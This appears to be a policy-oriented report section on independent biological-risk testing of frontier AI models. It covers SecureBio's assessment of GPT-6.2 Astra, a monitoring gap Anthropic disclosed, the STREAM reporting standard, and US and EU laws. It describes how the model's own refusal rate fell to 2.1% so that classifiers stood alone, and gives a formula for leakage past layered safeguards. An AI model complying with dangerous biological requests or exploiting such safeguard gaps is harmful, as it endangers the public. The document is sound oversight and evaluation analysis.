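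A lack of alerts can be a sign that monitoring has failed. Red-teamers had tried to get dangerous material on Anthropic's platforms, so a monitoring team that expected alerts from their work might have noticed that none arrived. Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to look for similar gaps. When The Next Web reported on the disclosure in August 2026, no rival had published a comparable account of its own safeguards.

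## Outside testers, public reporting and the law

Outsiders know about the gap in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Most biological test results also reach the public through the developer, which picks or writes the test, runs it, scores it and decides what to publish. Even an honest company can overlook its own mistakes, and a company with a release date has little reason to keep looking for them once the results support release.

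An outside tester adds questions that the developer did not write, and it judges the results without benefiting from the model's release. It can also compare models from different companies. SecureBio, for example, runs the same tests on many developers' models and on successive versions of each, so it can notice when a new version behaves differently from the last.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

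The dates in SecureBio's account show how little time there is between a finding and a launch.

| Date in 2026 | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 0 | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to the model |
| 30 October | 4 | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | 11 | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates |
| 13 November | 18 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
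| 17 November | 22 | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | 37 | SecureBio publishes a summary |

SecureBio received several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One had the biological classifiers switched off, another was railfree, and others had all the safeguards that ordinary customers would face. SecureBio tested them with written exams, agentic tasks and the BioTIER refusal test, and its virologists also questioned them manually.

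Testing several variants helps locate a fault. If the full product refuses a request, either the model or the classifier may have stopped it. Switching the classifier off shows what the model does alone.

The most important finding was the safeguard fault in the test involving DNA orders. With the classifiers off, the early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment because the classifiers blocked the answers the model would have given, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed the fault.

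It still mattered, because the classifiers had no second barrier behind them. If a classifier misses a share *m* of dangerous requests and the model refuses a share *r* of those it receives, the share that gets past both is

*m*(1 − *r*)

If the classifier misses 1% of requests like these, almost all of that 1% gets through when *r* is 2.1%, and none does when *r* is 100%. The difference is greatest when the developer turns the classifier off for a vetted customer, because *m* is then 1. The early variant would then have complied with about 98% of such requests, though in some cases it first replaced the dangerous part with something harmless.

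SecureBio reported the problem in its preliminary findings, and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant, presumably among the versions that arrived on 6 November, that refused every request. The correction is good evidence that OpenAI took the report seriously. It is weaker evidence that the model would again refuse dangerous requests in general, because SecureBio confirmed the correction with the same test that had exposed the problem. A developer could train a model to refuse one type of request without changing how it responds to related ones.

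OpenAI might have found the fault without help. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after noticing that the models had become easier to talk out of refusing. The quoted passages do not say whether this was the same problem.

### What 18 days allow

In eighteen days, SecureBio ran the VCT at least ten times, ran its other tests on the model, had specialists question it, and repeated a test after a correction. A laboratory trial would have taken much longer.

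The preliminary findings probably did more for safety than the final report. A fault reported on day 4 left OpenAI 18 days to fix it before release, while one reported on day 18 would have left four. A tester with limited time should therefore start with the tests most likely to reveal a broken safeguard, even if most readers are more interested in the capability scores.

The developer decides how much time there is. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, less than half as long.

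### Who controls the methods and the publication

SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in every assessment. They build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers. SecureBio decides on the methods, analyses the results and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report before publication so that it can point out confidential business information, but it may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

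OpenAI chooses when access begins and which versions of the model it provides. SecureBio asks for versions close to the launch product and for others without safety training. It promises to say publicly if its access was inadequate, but this does not oblige the developer to improve that access.

Money could also influence testers. SecureBio asks the company to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no funding for others. It discloses which, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also licenses its tests to several developers, which Mueller and Donoughe describe as a more durable model for the organisation. A tester that depends on developers for access and income has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if no payment depends on a particular score. SecureBio also helped to write AEF-1, so a review against that standard is partly a review against its own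 rules.

In one unfavorable report, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk BioTIER prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. Although SecureBio could publish this result, it had no power to make OpenAI act on it.

The public can check even less of some outside work. Turner, citing the system card, reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra would produce dangerous ideas from short, open-ended prompts. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group, because describing their findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. OpenAI quoted their overall verdict that the model was weak at producing such ideas. The secrecy is reasonable, but readers have to trust both the experts' judgement and OpenAI's choice of quotation.

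### Government institutes and Anthropic's reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its biological work includes measuring models' abilities and attacking their safeguards. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and reported weaknesses for the company to fix. The AISI assessment of GPT-6.2 that thezvi describes covered cybersecurity. The outside biological assessments he lists for that model came from Sequitur Research, SecureBio and the two experts.

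Unlike a nonprofit, a government institute can handle classified material and consult intelligence agencies about what real attackers lack. It is also more clearly independent of the companies, since it does not sell them tests. AISI still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement. It has paid for biology tests through a research contract with SecureBio. SecureBio also belongs to a consortium, led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor CBRN risks. SecureBio's part is to supply existing tests such as the VCT, write new ones for neglected scenarios, check their quality and collect human baselines.

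The same small organisation therefore supplies tests to developers, the American government and the European Union. This makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in the VCT would mislead all three. A government that wants a second opinion needs a different set of tests, because another body running the same tests would repeat any mistake in them.

Unlike outside testers, Anthropic's external reviewers judge whether the evidence in the company's risk reports supports the conclusions. They accepted the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, for example, but thought it rested on too few opinions. Such reviewers can notice a weak inference or an unfair comparison between people and a model. They would be unlikely to notice a fault like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared only when someone ran the model with its classifiers off. Testers, in turn, may never see the developer's internal reasoning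 from test scores to a decision, so neither job replaces the other.

The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will mainly build defences against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, and it lists no role for the lab in approving models. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it £200 million worth of computing, model credits, access and technical support, so it will depend on the two companies' products from the start.

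### The STREAM reporting standard

Most readers never see an outside tester's full report and have to judge a model from its system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a card should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and the companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

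- **Relevance:** which threat the test bears on, what score would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question with its answer.
- **Construction and marking:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking rules, and how well the markers agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the methods used to get its best performance.
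- **Results:** averages, margins of error, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** who the human experts were, how they scored, and how their conditions differed from the model's. A card without human scores should explain why and offer another comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, forecasts for later models, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

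Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave them out of the card, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then learn that someone without a stake in the release has seen the omitted details.

STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a poor benchmark. The scoring also excludes red teaming and trials with human participants, the methods that matter most for the higher thresholds, though the standard includes preliminary advice on trials.

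### How three system cards compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three cards from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed. Two analysts usually graded each test separately, then all three settled any differences, and the companies had a chance to object. All three analysts had helped write STREAM.

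| Card | Criteria at least partly met | A useful detail | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 on the long-form biology questions | Explained why it had changed ProtocolQA to short answers | Did not explain the effect of using an easier format for virology |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Gave human scores for the virology test | No sample from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons |
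| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Gave confidence intervals for the virology test | No human scores |

Small omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI's card gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on an early version of the VCT, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio tested the models in the select-all format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier single-answer format may have hidden the improvement because both models were close to its ceiling.

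Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved somewhat but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with published expert scores and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

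Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by some test in the three cards, including eight that were fully met. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. No card met the other seven criteria, even partly. The weakest points included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have proved the conclusion wrong.

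The last omission is the most serious, because a company can report every score accurately in a card and still be free to reach the same verdict whatever the scores are. A year and a half later, thezvi made the same complaint about a different model, asking which higher number would have changed the CB-2 verdict.

These grades describe cards written before STREAM existed, so they should not be applied to the cards of late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card lists its tests for High and Critical separately and has another heading for "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results were meant to count towards which threshold. But thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon often gave scores without a way to interpret them, which suggests that missing baselines are still a problem.

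### A checklist for the biology section of a card

Someone with an hour to spend on a card could look for answers to these questions:

1. Which version of the model took each test, and were its refusal training and classifiers on or off?
2. How many questions were there, in what format, and did the developer change the published test?
3. Who set the human baseline, and did they have the same time and tools as the model?
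4. How did the developer count refusals, and would another method move the score across a threshold?
5. What tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts did the model get, and was its score still rising at the largest budget?
6. How wide is the margin of error compared with the change the card reports?
7. What result would have led to a different decision, and did the developer write it down beforehand?
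8. Who tested the model from outside, for how long and with whose money, and did they publish a report of their own?

If a card doesn't include an answer to question 1, every low score is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to help or merely unwilling. A missing answer to question 7 affects the decision more than the scores, and a reader can often still learn a lot from the rest of the section.

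### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to test a model, disclose what it found, let an outsider check, or act at a particular level of danger. The main laws mostly require disclosure and let the developer decide what level of danger requires action.

| Law | Testing | Disclosure | Outside audit | Biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required for the most capable general-purpose models | A report to the EU's AI Office, with less for the public | The Code expects independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer writes its own measurable tiers |
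| California, SB 53 | The developer must follow its own published approach | A public framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Not required, but the developer must describe its use of outsiders | The developer writes its own |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer must follow its own published protocol | A public protocol, and reports of safety incidents to the state | Not required | The developer writes its own |

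The EU's rules go furthest on testing. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a malicious user might. The Code of Practice explains one way to comply and lists CBRN risks among those a developer must assess. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

According to the text that METR reproduces, the Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one above the model's current level. The highest CBRN tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* corresponds to Critical, so if a model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI would have to add a higher tier.

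It is debatable whether the existing tiers are measurable. OpenAI describes them as a system that "quantifies model capabilities", but no tier contains a number, and the second tier depends on what counts as "meaningful" assistance. OpenAI attaches numbers to individual tests, however, so a regulator might accept the tiers and those tests together as measurable.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and it covers expert-level help with a biological weapon. It does not specify what test score or degree of uplift is too high. A company with a vague threshold may therefore comply more easily than one with a strict threshold,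 because it has promised less.

Still, California can now fine a large developer for ignoring its published framework, whereas a developer that ignored its voluntary policy used to risk only embarrassment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Its main addition is a faster reporting requirement, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after establishing that one occurred. This would help after a serious failure of safeguards, but it doesn't bring in outside testers before release.

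Illinois' SB 315 is best read against the same four demands. The value of an "audit" under a state law depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework has not tested the model, and could approve a company whose framework requires very little.

OpenAI's compliance document shows how much discretion these laws give developers. The company says it "may" seek input from outside experts. It decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it is similarly safe, or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI released or tested new flagship models in April, June, September and November 2026, so most models would have a successor before their six-month review.

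Whether the laws cover a model also depends largely on the computing power used to train it. They therefore apply to general chatbots from the biggest companies but not to many biological design tools, which need far less computing power yet may be more relevant to someone who wants to create a novel organism.

Rules on materials avoid this gap because they apply no matter which tool a buyer used. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise," according to a Science report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

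### Should independent tests be compulsory?

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for a larger government role. Outside testers' access varies by developer, companies often set the scope of the tests, and no one is required to act on the findings. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra became known because OpenAI invited SecureBio to test the model and responded to its report, but the companies that least want scrutiny can choose not to invite outside testers.

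The US government responded to Anthropic's Fable model without a settled procedure. Officials feared that people could get around the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio argues that similar improvisation would be more dangerous in biology, where a model's abilities are harder to measure.

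Under its proposal, the federal government would require independent biological tests for any model it buys or deploys, but not every model would need a licence. Developers that submit to tests and fix the problems would receive some protection from lawsuits. Virginia is studying a related scheme in which companies would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

The protection from lawsuits would encourage companies to look for problems early, but it could also shield a company that passed a narrow test and then caused harm in a way the test did not cover. Limiting the protection to the specific risks the tester examined would reduce this problem. SecureBio's argument should be checked, though not dismissed, because the rule would increase demand for its services.

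The strongest objection to compulsory testing in biology is the need for secrecy, because it would give more people access to hazardous questions and to models without safeguards. SecureBio shares some of its tasks with nobody, withholds answers from developers and gives them only summary scores. These precautions help keep models from being trained on the answers, but they do not prevent the theft of a model without safeguards from the tester. A legal duty to grant access would therefore have to come with security standards for evaluators. Public disclosure is easier to limit, because a tester can publish a verdict and give the dangerous details only to a government institute.

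Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, because developers can reuse an exam such as the VCT for each new model. The same expense would be a greater burden for a small developer. A law could reasonably require the quick tests for each major release and leave the more expensive laboratory trials to a shared programme like the one METR's organiser proposed.

A shortage of qualified evaluators may limit outside testing more than a shortage of money. If twelve companies each released four important models a year and each assessment took 18 days, the assessments would take 864 days, enough to occupy between two and three teams every day of the year. Even that few teams could be hard to provide, because releases come in clusters and each team needs virologists who also understand AI models and can be trusted with hazardous material. If a law increased demand for assessments faster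 than the field could train people, companies might turn to evaluators who would approve any model.

The index of biological ability in SecureBio's proposal combines results from tests done on a computer. A reader who commented on the proposal asked how an assurance body would prove that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. No current test can prove that. A law that banned models above a fixed score would therefore rest on weak evidence, and developers would soon learn to train for the score.

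This objection is weaker for tests of safeguards. SecureBio could see that GPT-6.2 Astra no longer refused a kind of request that its predecessors had refused, without needing to know how much the model would help a novice. A legislature could start by requiring developers to let an independent tester check the safeguards of any model they treat as High or CB-1. The tester would check several variants of the model, early enough for the developer to fix any problems found. The law would have to define those levels in its own words, or a company could escape the requirement by rewriting its threshold.
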